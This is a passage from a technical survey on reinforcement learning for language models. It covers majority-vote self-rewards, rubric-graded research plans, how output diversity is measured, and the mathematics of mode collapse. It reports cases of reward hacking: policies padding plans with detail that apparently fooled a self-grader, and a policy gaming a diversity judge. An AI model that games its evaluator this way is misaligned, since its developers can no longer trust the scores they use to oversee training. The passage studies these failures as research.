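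Agreement is also a poor measure of progress. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement on the 2024 AIME rose much faster when rewards came from the majority vote than when they came from the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that intervenes when correct answers are disappearing from the votes. The survey notes that such methods reduce the bias but still take their reward from the model's own answers.

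### Withholding the reward from the answer

Ye and colleagues argue that collapse happens because changing a few answer tokens is much easier than improving the reasoning before them. Under the majority reward, the KL divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. Their method, OM-GRPO, calculates the reward from the final answers but excludes the answer tokens from the update. The policy can then increase its reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer.

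OM-GRPO also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with each answer's share of the total. In the example above, 18 gets 0.625, 12 gets 0.25 and 15 gets 0.125. The policy then compares its solutions two at a time and writes a short answer after each comparison. Eight solutions form 56 ordered pairs, which brings the pool to 64 answers, only eight of which need a full solution. Ye and colleagues found that this made the most common answer more likely to be right. Sampling 64 full solutions took far longer and gave no better results than sampling 16.

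They trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems. OM-GRPO remained stable for ten passes through the data, and the collapse returned when they removed the mask. Training also stayed stable when they gave the answer tokens a quarter of the usual update. At half, the policy gradually got worse, and at three-quarters it quickly collapsed.

Their largest reported gain over majority voting, 4.24 points, comes from test-time training. That figure averages two kinds of score: accuracy on a single attempt and the share of questions with at least one right answer in 4 to 16 attempts. Separating them changes the picture. These are averages over five maths tests, in percent:

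| Model and measure | Before training | Majority reward | OM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, single attempt | 27.3 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, any of several attempts | 49.6 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, single attempt | 27.6 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, any of several attempts | 46.3 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single attempt | 29.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, any of several attempts | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.2 |

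The majority reward made all three models more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find a right answer in several attempts. OM-GRPO mostly limited that decline. On the largest model, it did not improve single-attempt accuracy over majority voting.

The mask also does not correct the shared mistake. In the eight-answer example, the mean reward is now 0.47, so solutions ending in 18 have an advantage of +0.16 and those ending in 12 have −0.22. Training still favours the faulty reasoning, though by a smaller margin.

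### From maths to tasks without answers

Maths is useful here because researchers can hide the answers during training and then check the policy's answers against them. On a task without known answers, the rising reward and growing agreement would have looked like success, and a developer couldn't have used accuracy on a few labelled problems to decide when to stop training.

Some of the mathematical results don't carry over directly. A program can't take a vote between stories, but it could count recommendations in business advice. Suppose a policy writes eight memos about whether a shop should open a second branch, and five recommend opening it. Because the same policy wrote them all, those five may share a mistaken assumption about rents, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent advisers. Masking is also harder to apply. A developer could exclude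 a memo's recommendation from the update, but a counselling reply or a story has no separate answer to mask.

The confidence reward can be computed for any text, but it favours text to which the policy already assigns high probability. In writing, that probably means stock phrases and predictable plots.

Open-ended arguments raise a further difficulty because an essay fails if its reasoning doesn't support its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to check whether the reasoning in correct maths solutions supported the final answers. Llama models trained on eight problems with true answers quickly reached perfect training scores, but often wrote reasoning that didn't justify the answer.

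Before reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of extra mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions. The model could then improve under the majority reward, while a version trained on the same problems without the reasoning could not. For strategy, the closest equivalent would be a large collection of sound, detailed arguments, and someone would have to decide which arguments were sound.

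### Research plans graded by a copy of the model

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* tries to make an open-ended task checkable by working backwards from finished research. One language model reads a published paper and writes a research goal, a list of criteria that a valid plan must meet, and a summary of what the researchers did. Another model filters the results and keeps ten criteria per goal. The policy sees only the goal and writes a plan, which a frozen copy of the original policy grades using the criteria and the summary.

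This gives the grader an easier job than the writer. Finding a suitable control for an experiment may be hard, but checking a plan for a control described in the rubric is much simpler. The grader also checks each relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justified and efficient. A criterion counts only if the grader finds no violation. The researchers found that graders of this size were too lenient, so they told the grader to list the plan's weaknesses first.

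The reward is the share of criteria satisfied, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the required format. A plan that meets six of ten criteria gets 0.6 at 700 words and −0.4 at 800. Early runs without the word limit produced much longer plans.

The researchers trained the main policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on goals from machine-learning papers, then asked 25 experts to compare its plans with the original model's. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

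| Question | Judgements favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 comparisons and lost 2. This adds little to the 70% figure, because if each expert independently chose the trained model 70% of the time, we would expect about 34 unanimous wins and about 3 unanimous losses per 100 goals.

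This is better evidence than most self-graded training has, because experts spent a long time on the comparison. But the researchers chose the policy those experts judged with help from a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, which also scored plans during training. From about step 120, the scores from the policy's own copy kept rising, but Claude's scores began to diverge from them. Later plans also contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect was fooling the grader, so they used the policy from step 100. Without a stronger judge, they would have needed experts to find that stopping point, and the experts saw no plans from later in training.

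The two graders also disagreed about cost and effort. As training went on, the copy gave the plans higher marks for efficiency, while Claude gave them lower ones. The experts' low ratings for feasibility support Claude's marks. A systematic error in self-grading made the plans worse in a way that people noticed, even though they preferred the plans overall.

In further tests, GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet graded plans in machine learning, medicine and other sciences. The paper's abstract reports relative gains of 12% to 22%, but its main results section reports 10% to 15%. Claude had helped to filter the training data and choose the stopping point, so the jury was not fully independent of the training. When the jury used the experts' guidelines, its majority verdicts agreed only modestly with the experts' verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is the agreement expected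 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Training on medical goals improved plans in machine learning by 15% and in the other sciences by 17.5%. The policy may have learned planning skills that apply across subjects, but it may also have learned a thorough writing style that language models reward in any subject. We can't separate the two effects using the jury's marks.

### What a plan's score can show

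A reader can spot some faults in a plan before anyone does the research, such as ignoring a stated budget, lacking a comparison group or not specifying what will be measured. A score can capture these faults, and the experts' ratings suggest that training reduced them. The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

A score is weaker evidence of whether the plan would work. The experts were only predicting research outcomes, because nobody carried out any of the plans. When marking individual criteria, they also tended to give credit for anything the plan addressed, even imperfectly. A policy that learns to mention every likely concern could therefore impress both its own grader and a careful human reader without solving the problems it mentions.

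In an experiment with a smaller policy, Claude judged that the summaries of the published research met 24.1% of the criteria, while untested plans from a trained model with 4 billion parameters met 29.7%. The researchers explain that the summaries were vague and left out important details. Since the summaries described completed, peer-reviewed studies, their lower score reflects how fully they described the work more than whether the work could succeed.

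A more thorough plan can be less likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has five essential steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working, so the whole plan succeeds 59% of the time. If the policy adds three essential steps that satisfy extra criteria, each also with a 90% chance of working, the plan's score rises but its chance of success falls to 43%.

Rubrics taken from a finished paper may also favour the method used in that paper. One goal in the dataset is to improve the instructions that language models use to operate software tools. Its rubric requires trial and error, although the goal requires only that updates be based on feedback from using the tools. A plan to learn from existing records of tool use might work just as well and still not earn the point.

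Researchers could test the score directly by carrying out random samples of plans from before and after training, but the samples would have to be large. If training raised the success rate from 40% to 50%, they would need about 385 plans in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

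## Mode collapse: what narrows, and how it is measured

Training small maths models on majority votes made them less likely to find at least one correct answer in several attempts, probably because their attempts had become more alike. This narrowing is called mode collapse when many other kinds of response would also be good. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and a collapsed policy puts most of its probability on a few peaks.

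The sameness can appear in three places, and each needs a different comparison. Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter:

| Where the sameness appears | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one prompt | Many answers from one model | Every lighthouse story ends in forgiveness |
| Across prompts | One model's answers to different prompts | The lighthouse story, the heist and the war story all end in forgiveness |
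| Across models | Answers from different models | Models from five companies all write the forgiveness story |

The stories in which "galactic" appeared whatever the prompt show sameness across prompts. Someone who asks for a single story can't detect any of the three kinds of sameness, but a teacher whose thirty pupils all used the same model might notice at once.

Mode collapse differs from reward hacking in that the repeated responses may all deserve their scores. A policy that always writes the same excellent story exploits no mistake in the evaluator. Reward hacking can also happen without collapse, for example if a policy pads its answers in many different ways.

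Variety also falls when training removes bad responses. Suppose a model writes 16 stories and six are garbled. If training replaces those six with good ones, the set becomes more uniform, but readers lose nothing. A fall in variety is evidence of mode collapse only if the good responses also become less varied.

### A sum, a story and a political question

A policy that always answers 1,200 to 48 × 25 hasn't collapsed, because that is the only right answer, but its methods can still narrow. It could subtract 2 × 25 from 50 × 25, or divide 4,800 by four. A tutoring model that only ever shows the first method has collapsed in its choice of method.

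For the lighthouse prompt, almost any plot would do, so a policy that keeps returning to one plot fits the definition well.

A contested question, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, is harder to classify. If the model argues for the same side every time, it has collapsed, however good the argument. If it gives the same fair summary of both sides every time, its responses are nearly identical, but each contains several views, and that may be what users want. The definition doesn't specify how often each side should appear.

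Opinion surveys provide a known distribution of human answers to compare a model's answers with. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a description of a survey respondent and asked it the same question 50 times. It gave the same answer every time for 57% of the respondent-question pairs. Each description listed only six attributes, such as age and income, and so fitted many people who disagree, which means the answers should vary even if a single person's would not.

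They then asked the model to state the whole population's distribution of answers in one call. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey. The stated distribution had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the combined answers of 100 simulated respondents, so the model described the spread of opinion more accurately than its simulated answers reproduced it.

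### Four measures of variety

Here are four invented lighthouse stories. The first three have the same plot, and the fourth doesn't.

| | Story |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mara found a letter behind the lamp. Her late father had written it. By dawn she had forgiven him. |
| 2 | Under the great lens lay an envelope addressed in his dead mother's hand. Tobias read until sunrise, and his anger left him. |
| 3 | The old keeper unfolded a page from the brother he had buried. When morning came, he was at peace. |
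| 4 | Mara found a letter behind the lamp. It listed three ships. By dawn she had let them all sink. |

**Unique word sequences.** This measure of lexical variety counts how many sequences of one to five tokens are distinct. One version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the number of distinct sequences by the number expected by chance:

EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

U is the number of distinct sequences, T is the total number and V is the size of the vocabulary. For short texts the result is close to U/T. If we count only word pairs within sentences, stories 1 to 3 contain 53 pairs, all distinct, so they score almost 1. Stories 1 and 4 have 23 distinct pairs out of 32 and score about 0.72. Three versions of one plot therefore score as more varied than two different plots.

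**Distance between embeddings.** An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the diversity score is the average distance over all pairs. This measure would probably detect some of the similarity among the first three stories. It might also place story 4 close to story 1, because both have a keeper, a lamp and a letter.

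**Logical disagreement** is scored with a classifier that estimates whether one output implies or contradicts another. The score is 0 if all outputs imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they fully contradict one another. The score is useful for advice, because "open the second branch" and "don't open it" are opposites but may share most of their words. It can mislead for fiction, because stories 1 to 3 contradict one another about who wrote the letter, which can raise their score.

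**The Vendi score** estimates an effective number of distinct outputs. It starts from a table of the cosine similarities between all K outputs, divides every entry by K, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which add up to 1. The score is then

exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is 1 if all K outputs are identical and K if they have nothing in common. For four stories, three identical and the fourth completely unlike them, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is about 1.75.

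The Vendi score can be much lower than the number of different plots. If 16 stories have 16 different plots, but every pair has a similarity of 0.7 because they all answer the same prompt, their score is only about 3.9.

### Measuring approach instead of phrasing

In maths, researchers can hold the answer fixed and ask people whether two solutions use the same method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this variation in method approach-level diversity. Two correct solutions differ in approach if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators labelled 80 pairs of solutions. Each pair received two labels, which agreed 80% of the time.

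Measures based on word sequences and embeddings both failed in the ways the lighthouse stories illustrate. Correct solutions to the same problem typically shared about 61% of their words because they restated the same conditions and set up the same quantities, which hid real differences. Rewording caused the opposite error. After small changes such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, pairs of solutions with the same approach tended to be further apart than pairs with different approaches.

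Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs. Against this standard, older measures could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

The grouping also gives a measure called coverage, the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions. Coverage includes only correct solutions, so removing wrong answers can't lower it. Training with GRPO lowered coverage from 2.30 to 1.79 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and from 1.96 to 1.76 for one with 7 billion.

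A method called DIVER adds a reward for varied text or varied equations. It kept those measures up during training, but coverage still ended between 1.52 and 1.88. About 81% of the later gain in textual variety came from pairs that used the same approach, so the policy was mostly writing the same solution in new ways.

Rewarding different approaches directly also failed. During training, a Qwen judge grouped the solutions, and the policy earned more for rarer approaches. Final coverage was 1.66 when measured with the Qwen judge but 1.43 with GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. Before training, GPT-5.2 had given the higher figure. The policy had hacked the diversity reward by learning differences that mainly the Qwen judge counted.

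### Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied responses were at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate checkpoints and the training data. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions. Each checkpoint wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and they measured variety only in the final answers, excluding any written reasoning.

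All the models started from one base model, which had only learned to predict text. Two lines, Think and Instruct, then went through supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Think line learned from 2.3 million worked answers written by two teacher models, and the Instruct line from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

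This table shows the average embedding distance on all 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's, and the distance between stories written for the same prompt:

| Model | All tasks, share of base variety kept | Distance between stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 0.540 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 0.240 |
| Think, after DPO | 34% | 0.205 |
| Think, final | 38% | 0.199 |
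| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 0.276 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 39% | 0.225 |
| Instruct, final | 34% | 0.202 |
| RL-Zero, average of six | 93% | 0.538 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety by 62% in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line, relative to the base model. DPO then reduced it by a further 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct, leaving both lines at about the same level.

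For stories, most of the narrowing was present after supervised fine-tuning. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the final models. Over the same training, the EAD score of the Think line rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models express similar content in varied words. But repetition within a single story also lowers EAD, so a drop in such repetition may explain some of the rise.

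GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the judge, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A base model is easy to beat because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions, but the result shows that individual stories can get much better while becoming much less varied as a group.

The Think line fell most on TruthfulQA (79%), a test of common misconceptions, and PRISM (78%), a set of conversations about values and contested topics. On PRISM, the Think line's answers still contradicted one another on average, while the Instruct line's didn't. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions came from a real range of views or from incoherence.

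They also made the Think models answer without written reasoning, to see whether the reasoning caused the sameness, and reported that variety did not recover. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. On news articles, the embedding distance rose from 0.09 to 0.22 while quality fell sharply.

### What the stages can't explain

These results show where the losses occur in one family of models. They don't isolate the effect of training on a reward, because Karouzos and colleagues compared finished checkpoints, and several things changed between stages.

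The 38% figure is easy to misread because the Instruct line's supervised stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62%, so this stage increased variety. The broader data may explain the recovery, but so may retraining a collapsed model.

The two DPO stages also used different preference data and started with different amounts of variety. Think had only 38% of its variety left before DPO, which removed about a tenth of that, while Instruct had 62% left and lost more than a third of it.

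The largest fall came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Jang and colleagues found something similar in a Mistral model whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. When asked to sample from a stated distribution, the model had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. Reward training may still have contributed indirectly to the fall in Olmo 3. One of the Think line's teachers, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning, and copying its answers could pass on any narrowing it had undergone.

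RL-Zero is poor evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety when a policy optimises an evaluator's score for its stories. Its rewards didn't score creative writing, and the training didn't improve the stories, which the judge preferred to the base model's only about half the time. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same story prompts with different rewards.

### Removing errors or narrowing good answers

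Karouzos and colleagues separated the two causes of falling variety on six tasks with checkable results. They calculated the embedding distance once for all 16 responses and once for the correct ones alone. If, for example, training lowered the distance from 0.30 to 0.10 for all responses and from 0.22 to 0.10 for correct ones, narrowing among correct answers would account for 0.12 of the total fall of 0.20, or 60%, and the removal of errors would account for the rest.

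| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

When a model's correct answers become less varied, developers gain less from sampling it repeatedly. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, taking a majority vote of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Much of that gap arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. An algebra test allows a fairer comparison, because two models both scored about 49% on it. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

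No program can sort stories into correct and incorrect, so nobody knows how much of the fall from 0.54 to 0.20 came from losing bad stories. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference-tuned models produced more variety than other models among high-quality outputs. Both results can hold if much of the base model's variety is in text that few readers would want.

### Sameness across models

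Switching models gives a writer new plots only if the models produce different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests from real users. Within a single model, the average similarity between responses to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

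Jiang and colleagues also found that, for each request, the 50 most similar responses came from about eight different models on average. They did not establish a cause, but they mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as possibilities.

Randomly paired responses to different requests are a poor baseline for these numbers, because their similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 partly reflects their different topics. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) compared responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These responses had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore did repeat themselves more than the shared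 request explains. But pairs exceeded 0.8 only two to three times as often, a much smaller difference than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret because nobody has measured the equivalent for 25 independent human writers. The models' figure would be 1 if each had its own distinct style and about 22 if they were interchangeable.

In Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time. A plot of the responses shows a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in 3.3%, and the rest used many rarer images. The description of two clusters was wrong, and the responses were, if anything,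 more concentrated on a single idea than that description implied.

In their own sample of 750 responses from newer models, the effective number of metaphors was 6.2. It fell to 1.9 when they excluded responses that offered several metaphors to choose from, because a few models that listed alternatives had made the whole group look more varied.

Rivers are also among the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might repeat them nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this with a small pilot of paid volunteers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

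### When asking for another view stops working

A model's narrow default matters less if the model can still give other answers when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models keep this ability after training. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable choices, one for each end of a cultural scale, such as individualism to collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one end, then tested them on new questions, with and without an instruction saying which end to answer from.

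Early in the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all the new questions. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to take the other side. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. With DPO and reinforcement learning, the effect was greater when the KL penalty was weaker. Because Dierking and colleagues varied the training themselves, their results are stronger evidence that training causes the effect than a comparison of finished checkpoints would be. However, they deliberately made the training one-sided, whereas ordinary preference data mixes many values.

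Most of the failures happened because the models could no longer identify which of the two choices matched the requested view, not because they refused. GPT-4o, by contrast, could still describe opinions it didn't express. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 could rarely identify or follow the opposing view. Brief further training on identification alone brought both abilities above 90% on new questions and left the default mostly unchanged. The identification and instruction prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may simply have helped with the other.

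The loss came later in training when the models answered in their own words. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing choice from a list could still argue for it, but this ability also declined with further training.

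## Why training on a reward narrows outputs

A policy's outputs could become more alike for several reasons. The reward objective may favour a narrow policy even if training works perfectly. The updates may make the policy's most common outputs even more likely, and the evaluator may score familiar text higher. Fine-tuning before reward training may also have narrowed the model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

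The usual objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, has the exact solution that appeared in the sycophancy example. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, derive it with a Lagrangian, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Write π(y) for the probability of response y under the policy, π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model, and r(y) for its reward. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the quantity

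r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this solution to work out how varied the best policy would be. Z cancels when we compare two responses, so the odds between them are

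π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two lighthouse stories, and the evaluator scores one 0.80 and the other 0.70. At β = 0.02, the best policy favours the first by about 148 to 1 (e^5). At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the odds are about 10⁴³ to 1. The 0.1 gap may reflect only a quirk of the evaluator, but it almost eliminates the second story.

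Now suppose both stories score 0.80, but the reference model is four times as likely to write the first. The exponential equals 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 for any β. The KL penalty therefore preserves the reference model's imbalance.

When two responses differ in both reward and starting probability, only one value of β makes them equally likely. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the first response has a reward of 0.75 and the second has a reward of 1.0, but the reference model is about 6.7 times as likely to produce the first. The two become equally likely at β = 0.25 / ln 6.7, or about 0.13. The first response is more likely above that value, and the second is more likely below it. In their simulation, the more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts.

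Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that researchers have neglected the type of penalty. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it charges heavily for dropping anything the reference model often writes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under forward KL is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

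where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the stories scoring 0.80 and 0.70, this gives odds of about 10 to 1 at β = 0.02, compared with 148 to 1 under reverse KL. The type of penalty can therefore matter, although the same β need not mean the same strength in both. With equal rewards, the odds stay at 4 to 1 under either penalty.

### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

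Juneja and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same solution, that the policy cannot collapse onto one response or a small set of responses. Their reason is that an exponential is never zero, so every response the reference model could produce keeps some probability.

The mathematics is right, but the best policy can still have almost no variety. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write any of ten different stories, and their rewards are spaced 0.1 apart. At β = 0.02, the best policy writes the top story 99.3% of the time and the bottom one with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Someone who asks for 16 stories has a 90% chance of getting the same one every time. The effective number of stories, calculated from the entropy as in the Vendi score, is 1.04.

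Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates near the highest rewards as the penalty shrinks. Their theorem rules out a probability of exactly zero, but someone reading a few dozen stories couldn't tell zero from a very small probability.

### Whether common outcomes reinforce themselves

The formula describes where training would end with perfect optimisation. It predicts that equally rewarded responses keep their original odds relative to each other, and GX-Chen and colleagues' small simulations matched this prediction. However, when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both, all but one of the ordinary runs across a range of β values ended up producing only one of the two numbers.

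Most runs settled on 1, which the original model favoured. The formula predicts such a complete collapse only if the original model almost never produced 2, and it can't explain a run that settled on 2. Something in the training process must have pushed the policy away from the best solution.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected reward strengthens whichever outcomes the policy samples most, even when other outcomes are equally good. Suppose a policy writes a forgiveness plot 40% of the time, a revenge plot 10% of the time and garbled text the rest of the time. The evaluator gives a reward of 1 to either plot and 0 to garbled text. The average reward is 0.5, so both plots have an advantage of +0.5. But the forgiveness plot comes up four times as often, so it receives four times as many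 upward updates.

Their proof uses a simple model in which one adjustable number controls each outcome. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage. For the two plots this is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the odds rise above 4 to 1. If we follow the same equations further, the odds reach about 10 to 1 when garbled text has fallen to 10% of outputs, and about 30 to 1 when it has fallen to 1%.

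Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards, but it follows from their equation only if some other outcome earns a lower reward. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. The drift also slows as the garbled text disappears.

The paper's title attributes the narrowing to the expected reward, but the update rule matters too. Because the two plots have equal advantages, a different rule could multiply both probabilities by the same factor at each step, which would maximise the same expected reward and keep the odds at 4 to 1. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model. With enough training, it would restore 4 to 1 in the simple model, but its effect is weak when β is small, and a real run may stop long before the odds recover.

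Sinha and colleagues tested their explanation on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Choosing evenly among the paths would lead to the first destination five times as often as the second. After training with GRPO and a bonus for randomness, the policy went to the first destination almost every time, although it had found both early in training. A plot that a model can word in many ways may have a similar advantage over one it can word in only a few.

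They propose dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. Here is how this would change the rewards for eight invented stories:

| Outcome | Stories | Usual reward | Usual advantage | Corrected reward | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness | 5 | 1 | +0.125 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Revenge | 2 | 1 | +0.125 | 4 | +2 |
| Garbled | 1 | 0 | −0.875 | 0 | −2 |

Training now favours the revenge plot until both plots are equally common. In general, the corrected method settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This can be a poor target for open-ended tasks. If two excellent plots each get a reward of 0.9 and 100 mediocre ones each get 0.3, the policy would write an excellent plot only 6% of the time.

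### Evaluators that prefer familiar text

Typicality bias is a tendency to prefer text to which a language model would assign a high probability. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that human annotators have this bias and pass it on to preference models. Skobelev, Fithian and Han summarise the evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Among equally correct responses, annotators tended to favour those to which base models gave a higher probability. A preference model that learned these choices perfectly would therefore favour conventional text.

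The formula for the best policy shows how this could narrow outputs. Suppose the score is a response's quality plus α ln π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the bias. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

With α = 0.02, a story four times as probable as another of equal quality scores only 0.028 higher. At β = 0.02 the exponent on π_ref is 2, so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. At β = 0.005 the exponent is 5, and the odds exceed 1,000 to 1.

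Responses matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. Clear, idiomatic writing is easier to read and more probable under a language model, so annotators may partly be choosing better prose. In Fein and colleagues' tests, preference scores were on average only weakly related to how typical a text was of a particular language model, but even a weak bias can matter when β is small.

An evaluator without any such bias can also reduce variety, because it gives a single score to a response that readers disagree about. According to earlier work cited by Skobelev and colleagues, a single reward may not represent a population with several distinct preferences. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the forgiveness story and 40% prefer the revenge story. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two stories' scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model is equally likely to write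 either story, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the forgiveness story about 58 times as often as the revenge story, so 40% of readers rarely get the story they prefer.

### Narrow and broad fine-tuning data

The reference model may be narrow before reward training begins. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers measured how much the labels varied.

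Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones wrote less varied stories. Springer and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contains relatively few kinds of response, and that larger models copy this narrow range more exactly. Comparing released models can't separate the effect of fine-tuning data from everything else their developers did after pretraining. The researchers' own fine-tuning runs provide stronger evidence, because models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding examples reduced variety further.

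Skobelev and colleagues show that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow outputs. They measure the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, then divide the model's probability by that of the population it should imitate. If people split 60/40 between two answers, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time. If a model splits 90/10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.6. The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

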